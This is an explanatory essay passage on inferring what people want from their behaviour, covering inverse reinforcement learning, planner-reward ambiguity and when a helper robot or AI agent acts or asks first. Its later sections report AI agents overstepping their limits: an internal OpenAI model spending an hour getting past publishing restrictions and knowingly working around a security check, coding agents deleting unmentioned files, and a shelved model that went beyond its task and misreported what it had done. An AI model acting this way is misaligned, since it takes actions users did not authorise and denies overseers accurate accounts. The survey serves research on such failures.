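*P* is the probability that an action leads to the situation *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the total reward she can expect from then on if she keeps to her policy. A reward that is the same everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes *V* the same everywhere and the two sides equal. Walking to the kettle and walking into the garden are therefore both optimal for someone who doesn't care where she goes.

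Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. If she sometimes makes mistakes, as the robot's formula allows, doubling her rewards changes her behaviour, but halving β exactly cancels that change. So the robot cannot tell whether she wants tea badly but chooses carelessly, or wants it only mildly and chooses carefully.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious case, which researchers call potential-based shaping. Give each situation any number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for each move to

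*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ sets how much later rewards count. The best policy stays the same. Suppose that tea is worth 10 to her, each move costs 1, γ is 1, and Φ is 4 at the table and 0 everywhere else.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to table | −1 | 3 |
| Table to kettle | 9 | 5 |
| Table to sink | −1 | −5 |
| Whole trip to the kettle | 8 | 8 |
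| Whole trip to the sink | −2 | −2 |

With the shaped reward, she seems to enjoy reaching the table. But when she leaves, she loses whatever she gained by arriving, so the totals don't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition to the reward can change the best policy in some environment. Engineers use the result to give a learning agent hints without changing what it should end up doing.

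Rescaling and shaping do little harm while the kitchen stays the same, because the robot would help her the same way under either reward. The robot can also reject the constant reward if it assumes that people who don't care wander at random. A larger problem is that the robot cannot learn from her behaviour how she feels about outcomes that cannot happen there. If the house has no coffee, the robot cannot tell whether she loves it or hates it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that, for this kind of reason, none of the standard methods can guarantee that an inferred reward will still be right when the effects of actions change.

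Watching a perfect planner act in more environments helps an observer infer its reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the observed environments differ enough, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if other rewards also fit the behaviour.

### When she may be planning badly

Varied environments do not help if the robot is also unsure how well she plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two hidden things, a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner, which includes all her biases and bad habits, turns what she wants into a policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Even an observer who knows π completely cannot work out *R*, because for any reward there is some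 planner that would produce the same policy.

Suppose the woman walks to the kettle. At least four pairs explain it.

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action for her goal | To reach the kettle |
| Takes the worst action for her goal | To stay away from the kettle |
| Walks to the kettle whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Takes whichever move pleases her most right now | To make exactly the moves she makes |

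The pair in which she works against herself follows a general rule. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* with reward −*R* produces the same policy as *p* with reward *R*. A robot that only had to predict her could use either pair, but a robot meant to help her would hand her a mug if she wanted tea and stand in her way if she wanted to avoid the kettle.

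The earlier example of the kettle and the sink shows the limits of watching someone. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% probability that she always works against her own goals. She steps left with probability 0.88 if she plans well and wants the kettle, or if she works against herself and wants the sink. After one step left, the probability that she wants the kettle is 0.87, and after two it is 0.97. More steps left never raise it above 0.99, because the probability that she works against herself stays at 1%. If the robot had started with a 50% probability that she works against herself, the probability that she wants the kettle would have stayed at 50% too.

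Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But adding a line or two to a program for the policy is enough to describe the pair in which she walks to the kettle whatever she wants, or the one in which she enjoys each move for its own sake. Both are therefore about as simple as a pair can be. The reversed pair is the true pair with little more than two minus signs added, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between those two either.

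They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent one in which the true pair was the shortest program, though few people would call such a language reasonable. Bennett and Maruyama's preference for the weakest rule would not help, because all four pairs permit the same behaviour.

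### What "she plans as I do" adds

The robot can use its model of itself to fill in the woman's unknown planner. If it assumes that she has the same planner as it does, only her reward is unknown, and it can rule out the pair of planner and reward in which she dreads the kettle. This gives the right answer only to the extent that she plans like the robot.

Her behaviour cannot confirm that she plans as the robot does. Even if the robot's own policy has predicted her movements for a month, the reversed planner with the reversed goals would have predicted them just as well, so the predictions are no evidence for one explanation over the other.

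Her behaviour can count against the assumption that she plans as the robot does, but only if the robot also limits what she might want. Suppose she circles the table three times before going to the kettle. If her goal must be the kettle or the sink, a planner like the robot's explains this poorly, and the robot should suspect that she plans differently. If she may want anything, the robot can keep the assumption and conclude that she enjoys circling the table. Her behaviour can therefore test the self-model only in combination with an assumption about which goals are plausible.

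Evidence that she plans like the robot has to come from somewhere else. The evidence would be strongest if she were another robot of the same make, because the builder could compare their programs without watching either of them move. The possible sources of evidence about a person are weaker.

Biology makes it very unlikely that she works against all her goals, since an animal that avoided food whenever it was hungry would soon die. But natural selection allows plenty of smaller errors, so we can't use it to tell whether she took a third biscuit because she wanted it or because she failed to resist it. The argument also assumes that she wants what helps her survive, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

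The assumption is better supported between two people who learned to make tea in the same house than between a person and a robot trained in a simulator. Even people disagree about which behaviour should be explained as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions.

Speaking is an action too, so even if she says that she is making tea, the robot has to assume that she uses words to get what she wants, as Grice thought cooperative speakers do. Someone who chose her words as badly as the reversed planner chooses its steps would say she was making tea when she didn't want any. The assumption about her words is still useful because it is separate from one about how she walks. If she speaks sincerely, then hearing "I'm making tea" just before she sets off for the kettle is good evidence that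 her walking serves her goals.

Looking at how a person reaches decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and must call or fold. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have judged from her cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These explanations attribute exactly opposite rewards to her. If Alice were a program, one could check whether her estimate of who would win came from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that requires knowing which parts of the program represent the cards and which represent Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this is the symbol grounding problem again, applied to another agent's internal symbols.

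### How errors about her planning carry over

Any assumption about how a person plans will be partly wrong, as it was for the woman in the wheelchair. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite writing through the night. A system that instead assumed she put too much weight on immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

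Skalse and Abate asked which errors of this kind an observer can tolerate. They call a model of behaviour robust to an error if, given unlimited data, it still leads to a reward with exactly the same best policies as the true reward. A model that assumes perfect choice is robust to no error. The noisy model, in which better actions are more likely, still gets the best policies right as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation and every other action at least sometimes. But if the inferred reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β.

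None of the standard models is robust to a wrong γ, or to a wrong belief about what the person's actions lead to, yet researchers usually choose γ fairly arbitrarily. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows how an inference can go wrong by simulating a person who looks at most four steps ahead. She heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the one at the top. An observer who thinks she sees the whole grid concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

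Exact agreement is a strict standard, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct reward. They then studied the size of the errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and concluded that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It first proved that, when actions are continuous, for any set of observations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts in every situation, but whose reward the observer infers badly wrong. However, the proof had to construct this person by changing her behaviour at precisely the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

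They then added an assumption. Roughly, as a reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive does not become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. If θ\* is the list of numbers that describes her true reward and θ̃ is the observer's estimate, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) *D*.

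*D* measures how far the model's predictions are from her behaviour in the situations she meets, and *c* measures how strongly the assumption holds. A more accurate model of her therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error in the reward.

The guarantee can be very loose. If the observer's only mistake is using γ̃ where her true value is γ\*, Hong and colleagues show that

*D* ≤ 2*A* *R*<sub>max</sub> |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

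where *A* is the number of actions and *R*<sub>max</sub> the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and values of 0.95 and 0.90, the limit on *D* is 100. A model that far off could typically give her actions a probability *e*<sup>100</sup> times too low, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more reassuring. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and an observer had to infer where the pad was. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were experts might put the pad in the wrong place. The observer's estimate steadily improved as Hong and colleagues made its model of the players more accurate. But the observer had only one number to infer, and they assumed from the start that the data would identify it.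 Their result applies once an observer has ruled out the reversed planner, and doesn't show how to rule it out.

### Learning someone's biases

The robot could try to learn how a person plans instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues tested this with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, which moved around grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The researchers used a neural network that could imitate many planners to represent *p*.

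They tried two ways to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The first method trained the network on tasks where the demonstrator's reward was known, then held the planner fixed and inferred the rewards for other tasks. The second started with a network that planned almost perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the available reward an agent earned by acting on the rewards each method inferred, averaged over all the demonstrators. It also shows how often each method predicted a perfect demonstrator's moves in new grids.

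| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy planning | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method with no starting assumption predicted the moves best, but an agent that acted on the rewards it inferred earned almost nothing. The method had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward had little to do with what the demonstrator wanted. This result illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and shows that builders can be misled if they judge a robot's understanding by how well it predicts.

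The learned planner was also less accurate than an exact program. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planner led to 98.1% of the reward, and the network trained on known rewards led to 86.9%. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each planned the same way in every grid, whereas real people may well have different biases when cooking and when banking. Still, the kitchen robot can use the method that did best here if it learns from trips whose purpose the woman has stated and trusts what she says.

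More recent research mostly assumes a particular kind of human limitation instead of learning everything. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot that infers intent by assuming that people plan imperfectly, both in ordering steps and in choosing how to move. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to.

People may ignore something they care about because they haven't noticed it. If the woman carries a full mug over her laptop, she may not mind the risk, or she may not have noticed the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot work out which features her demonstrations left unclear, draw her attention to them and ask for another demonstration. The method then allows for the possibility that she was careless about a feature the first time and careful the second. This works only if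 her reward is the same both times, which the method assumes.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

People usually infer what others want well enough. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if behaviour alone can't settle what somebody wants, and people still largely agree about it, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. People's success is therefore no evidence that a robot without those assumptions could do the same. People also use these assumptions to judge whether they have inferred correctly. A host who makes a guest tea and gets a smile assumes the guest wanted tea, though the guest may only have been polite.

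In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that it might be enough to assume people make good use of limited time and thought. The observer would then expect someone to follow habits when planning takes a lot of time or thought, and would give more weight to choices the person had thought about for longer. A planner that reliably picked the worst action would be very unlikely, because finding the worst action takes as much thought as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. But it is the kind of assumption they said an observer needs, and it suits people better than assuming they plan like a robot.

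Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection, which is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person's preferences already exist and only need to be inferred. They argue that people often construct a preference when they have to choose, by judging the options against several values and then weighing those values against each other. Sometimes this weighing fails, as it might for someone choosing between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If she did find them equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle her choice, but it may not.

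A reward function can't represent this, because it gives every option a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend alternatives such as giving each option a range. If staying is worth between 3 and 8 and moving is worth between 4 and 7, the ranges overlap and the system can leave the choice open.

The robot can also influence the preference it is trying to infer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system that gives people what they say they want may have shaped those wants itself. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes that they like the product when they buy it. A robot that put tea in front of the woman every morning might get her into the habit of drinking it, then count each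 cup as proof that it had been right about her preference.

This objection is weak for a request like "pass me the blue mug", where she has almost certainly made up her mind. It is stronger for how she wants to spend her retirement, or whether she would like the robot to do all her cooking. A self-model adds to the difficulty because, if the robot's own choices come from a single reward, running its policy in her place will always produce a definite ranking, even when she has not decided.

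## Acting on an inferred intent

Once the robot has estimated what the woman wants, it has to decide whether to act on the estimate, ask her first or leave her alone. It also has to decide what to do when she intends something foolish or harmful.

### Choosing what to serve

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguished six things that engineers might want an AI system to follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. A system would usually do the same thing whichever of the six it followed. For each consecutive pair, the table gives a case where the two conflict.

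| Situation | One target | The next target |
|---|---|---|
| She says to put everything on the counter in the dishwasher, and her phone is there | Instruction: wash the phone | Intention: leave the phone |
| She asks the robot to stop bringing biscuits, but eats them whenever it does | Intention: bring none | Revealed preference: bring them |
| She reaches for the milk, not knowing that it has gone off | Revealed preference: pass the milk | Informed preference: warn her |
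| She knows what salt does to her blood pressure and still wants it | Informed preference: pass the salt | Interest: keep it from her |
| The last of the soup would do her good, but it belongs to her flatmate | Interest: serve it to her | Values: leave it |

An engineer who chooses a method of inference also partly chooses which kind of preference the agent will try to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) links inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove a person's cognitive biases to informed preferences. Revealed preferences are a poor guide on their own because people prefer some things that harm them, and their preferences adapt to what they are used to, according to the objections summarised in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024).

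Gabriel favoured values over intentions, because a person's intentions may be faulty, and she may have none in a situation she didn't foresee. But intentions seem the better starting point for a household robot. If the robot gets her intention wrong, she can correct it. If it kept the salt from her for her own good, it would have to be right about what was good for her, and it would have a reason to ignore her objections. Moral values can still limit what the robot will do for her.

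In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the term intent alignment for a system that is trying to do what we want it to do. By this definition, a robot that brings the bowl because it misunderstood "the blue one" is still aligned, but one that knows she wants the mug and hides it is not. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) treats understanding what people want as a separate problem. The distinction matters to an engineer because a robot that misunderstands her needs better evidence or a better model of her, while one that understands and does something else needs a different objective.

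### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) described a way to give a robot such an objective. It defined a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The human knows what the reward is, but the robot starts out uncertain, so it gets more reward by learning what the human wants. The robot does not simply copy the reward it infers. If it did, it would try to get a cup of tea for itself after watching the woman make one.

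Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot only watches and that the human acts as if she were alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of a human and a robot preparing a meal together. The human has a reason to show the robot which recipe she has in mind, and the robot can start helping before it is sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when the two cooperate, the best strategy may include teaching by the human and active learning by the robot.

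Inference is still difficult in the game. The robot needs a model of how she chooses, because it can't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. The game also assumes that she has a definite reward, which may not be true of her larger decisions.

### When to ask

Asking is the simplest kind of active learning. Suppose that the right help is worth 10 to the woman, the wrong help costs her 5, and a question costs her 2 in time and attention but always settles the matter. If the robot asks, the result is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If it acts on a goal that has probability *p*, the expected value is

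10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5.

This is more than 8 only when *p* is above 0.87. The table applies the rule to probabilities from earlier examples. In the last two rows, she uses a wheelchair and sets off to the left whether she wants the kettle or the sink.

| What the robot goes by | Its probability | Value it expects from acting | What it does | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The blue one" | 0.60 | 4.0 | asks | 8.0 |
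| "The blue one" and a step left | 0.92 | 8.8 | acts | 8.8 |
| One step left, uncorrected self-model | 0.88 | 8.2 | acts | 2.5 |
| One step left, hedged self-model | 0.76 | 6.4 | asks | 8.0 |

With the uncorrected self-model, the robot acts when the true probability is only 0.5, which leaves her 5.5 worse off on average than if it had asked. The hedged robot's probability levels off at about 0.82, so it keeps asking until it has learned how she gets around the kitchen.

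The robot should act only when *p* is above 1 − *c*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from the right help, *L* is the loss from the wrong help and *c* is the loss from asking a question. If *L* is 50, perhaps because the robot would pour away a stock that had simmered all day, it should ask unless *p* is above 0.97. If instead *c* is 5 because she is on the phone, it can act when *p* is above 0.67.

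She can sometimes make her goal clear enough that the robot doesn't need to ask. Suppose the kettle and the sink are both straight ahead, so her first steps don't show which one she wants, and the robot asks. Starting to the left would take extra effort, which counts as a loss of 1, but it would make clear that she wanted the kettle. The result is then worth 9, so in the cooperative game she should take the longer route. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out a drawback: she has to think about how the robot learns as well as about making tea.

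Asking doesn't always reveal the intended object either. Suppose it does so with probability *q*, and the robot otherwise acts on its 0.6 probability that the mug is intended. Asking is then worth 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) − 2 = 2 + 6*q*, which is more than the 4 from acting without asking only if *q* is greater than 1/3.

### Whether AI agents ask

Language models often recognise an ambiguous question without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one reading, such as "Who was the president?" When asked whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified about 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. The models may be worse at recognising ambiguity than this suggests,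 because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

Newer models show a similar gap when they use tools. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 scenarios in which an agent might act or check first. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and it can move a file to the bin or delete it permanently. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether to take a proposed action, then carried out 48 of the tasks themselves. Every model asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't show why the models asked less often when acting.

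Pochampally also separates asking for a fact from asking for permission. The calculation above covers only the first. The robot may be certain that the woman wants the cupboard cleared and still need her permission to throw out her grandmother's teapot. A written rule may help with this. When the right decision followed from an explicit rule, the three models Pochampally tested averaged between 97.3% and 100% accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask.

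A misreading does more harm when the agent works for a long time before anyone sees the result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that search the literature and write long reports. They removed details from the requests, such as the period or population of interest, or replaced technical terms with vague ones. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked the sources would find little wrong.

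Stating the assumption did not reliably help. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had not noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the gaps that were hardest to fill by guessing.

Agents often ask the wrong thing, so getting them to ask more is not enough. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on website tasks for simulated users, who put each request in their own words. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the users' wording. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% were about something the user had left out. If the kitchen robot's questions worked only 24% of the time, it would do better to hand over the mug than to ask.

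When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion of the users' tasks fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In 59.9% of the cases where an agent lost points, it had tried to do something the user asked for and got it wrong, while only 17.1% of the cases were due entirely to things the user never mentioned. Another language model played all the users, and real people might leave out more.

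Models also differ in whether they tend to ask too many questions or too few. *LHAW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Excess questions waste people's effort, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, the irrelevant answers to such questions can cancel any benefit from asking.

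Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about everything or ask vague questions. They instead train a model with two rewards. The first depends on whether the model asks when the request is ambiguous. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so a vague question receives little reward.

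### Taking words too literally or presuming too much

An agent can know a lot about what a person wants and still misjudge what to do. A robot might take her request too literally and put the phone in the dishwasher, or assume too much and throw out her old letters when she says "I should really tidy up."

The woman may have a goal without wanting the robot to act on it. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants her parents well looked after but doesn't intend her employee to look after them. The robot may infer correctly that the woman would like to be on better terms with her sister, but she hasn't asked it to ring her sister.

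Models seem to respect this limit better when they judge a proposed action than when they are carrying out a task. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, a user asks for a review of tomorrow's calendar, and the proposed action is to move a meeting. Every model's approval rate fell by at least 78 percentage points when the request no longer covered the action. The three human annotators were more lenient and still cast 52.8% of their votes for acting. But Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that agents writing software sometimes deleted files or changed settings that nobody had mentioned. Claude Code never did so when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when the researchers removed that statement.

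Developers warn their models against both errors. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model doing a long task should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The model should follow both the spirit and the letter of the instructions that take priority. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) adds that models can limit the harm from their mistakes by staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty.

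In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too freely. For example, if Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should mention the second but need not fix it. This rule also suits the kitchen, since mentioning a cracked plate barely interrupts the woman and leaves the decision to her. When it announced the document, Anthropic argued that a model that understands the reasons for a rule will handle new situations better than one that applies the rule mechanically. The company keeps some fixed rules for especially dangerous behaviour because they are more predictable and easier to test.

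### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI has reported that some of its own agents went beyond what people had authorised. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The user told the model to post some results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on came with general instructions to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, getting around restrictions that should have stopped it.

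A misunderstanding could explain part of this. The model had two conflicting instructions and might have misjudged which took priority. It might also have lost track of the user's instruction, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. Training the model to remember its instructions kept it aligned for longer. But the restrictions were further evidence that it should not publish, and it spent an hour getting past them.

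Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for a second incident. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security check blocked it. It then found a workaround and stated, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that the purpose was to get past the check, so it knew about the restriction and acted against it. OpenAI describes the general tendency as taking unwanted actions without permission "in pursuit of the user's goal". The model was pursuing something the user wanted in a way the user didn't want, so by Christiano's definition it was not fully aligned.

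Overstepping alone does not show which kind of failure occurred. If the kitchen robot hands over the blue mug when it should have asked first, it may have overestimated the probability that she wanted the mug, perhaps at 0.9 instead of 0.6. Or it may have had the probability right but learned in training that wrong help carries no penalty and a question carries a penalty of 5, so that acting seemed to be worth 6 and asking only 5.

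An engineer could test this by asking the robot, just before it acts, what she wants and what it is allowed to do. If it answers wrongly, it has misunderstood. If it answers correctly and then stays within its limits, it had probably failed to use what it knew when it wasn't asked, like the models in *DelegationBench*. If it answers correctly and oversteps anyway, better inference won't help, and the engineer has to change the robot's goal.

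In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in testing the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope.

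That trade-off suggests a problem of motivation. A model that learns to push through obstacles may come to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. The inaccurate reports also suggest this if the model knew what it had done, though it may have lost track. The press accounts all rely on a single report in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the report did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI has not yet investigated the cause, so the evidence is weaker than in the incident with the security check, where the model stated its purpose.

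### When people disagree or intend harm

The robot may have to serve several people who want different things. Suppose a guest asks it to throw away a chipped blue mug that the woman has kept for twenty years. The robot understands the guest perfectly, so it can't decide what to do by estimating his intent better.

AI companies deal with this by ranking the people and organisations that can give instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command, with the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products with its models, then those from users. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a similar order in Claude's constitution, with Anthropic first, then businesses that deploy Claude, then users. In the kitchen, the woman would outrank her guest. But if she has never mentioned the mug, the robot has to infer what she would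 say, and it may be wrong. Since it can't retrieve the mug once the rubbish has gone, it should ask her.

A ranking also leaves out people who give no instructions, such as the flatmate whose soup is in the fridge. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks how far an assistant should consider the interests of people other than its user. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) criticises alignment research for focusing on a single operator, and argues that people need to agree on the principles AI systems follow so that some don't impose their views on the rest.

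Sometimes the woman's plan will not get her what she wants. If she puts a mug with a metal rim in the microwave to heat her tea, the metal may cause sparks, so a robot that serves her intent should stop her or speak up. The salt is different because she knows the risk to her blood pressure and has accepted it. The robot can mention the risk once, but should then pass the salt.

A robot designed only to carry out its user's intent would help her hurt somebody else if that was what she intended, and the better it understood her, the more useful its help would be. Developers therefore make exceptions to obedience. Under the Model Spec, a model should follow users' and developers' instructions except in certain categories of request, where it should refuse or help only in a safe way.

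The robot should be careful about inferring such an intent from weak evidence. Suppose that one request in a thousand for a bread knife comes from someone who means harm, and that such a person is ten times as likely as other people to sound angry. If the woman asks angrily, the probability that she means harm is still only about 1%. A refusal would be wrong about 99 times out of 100, and she could fetch the knife herself. But if she asked the robot to hold the cellar door shut while her flatmate was inside, it could refuse without inferring anything about her motives.
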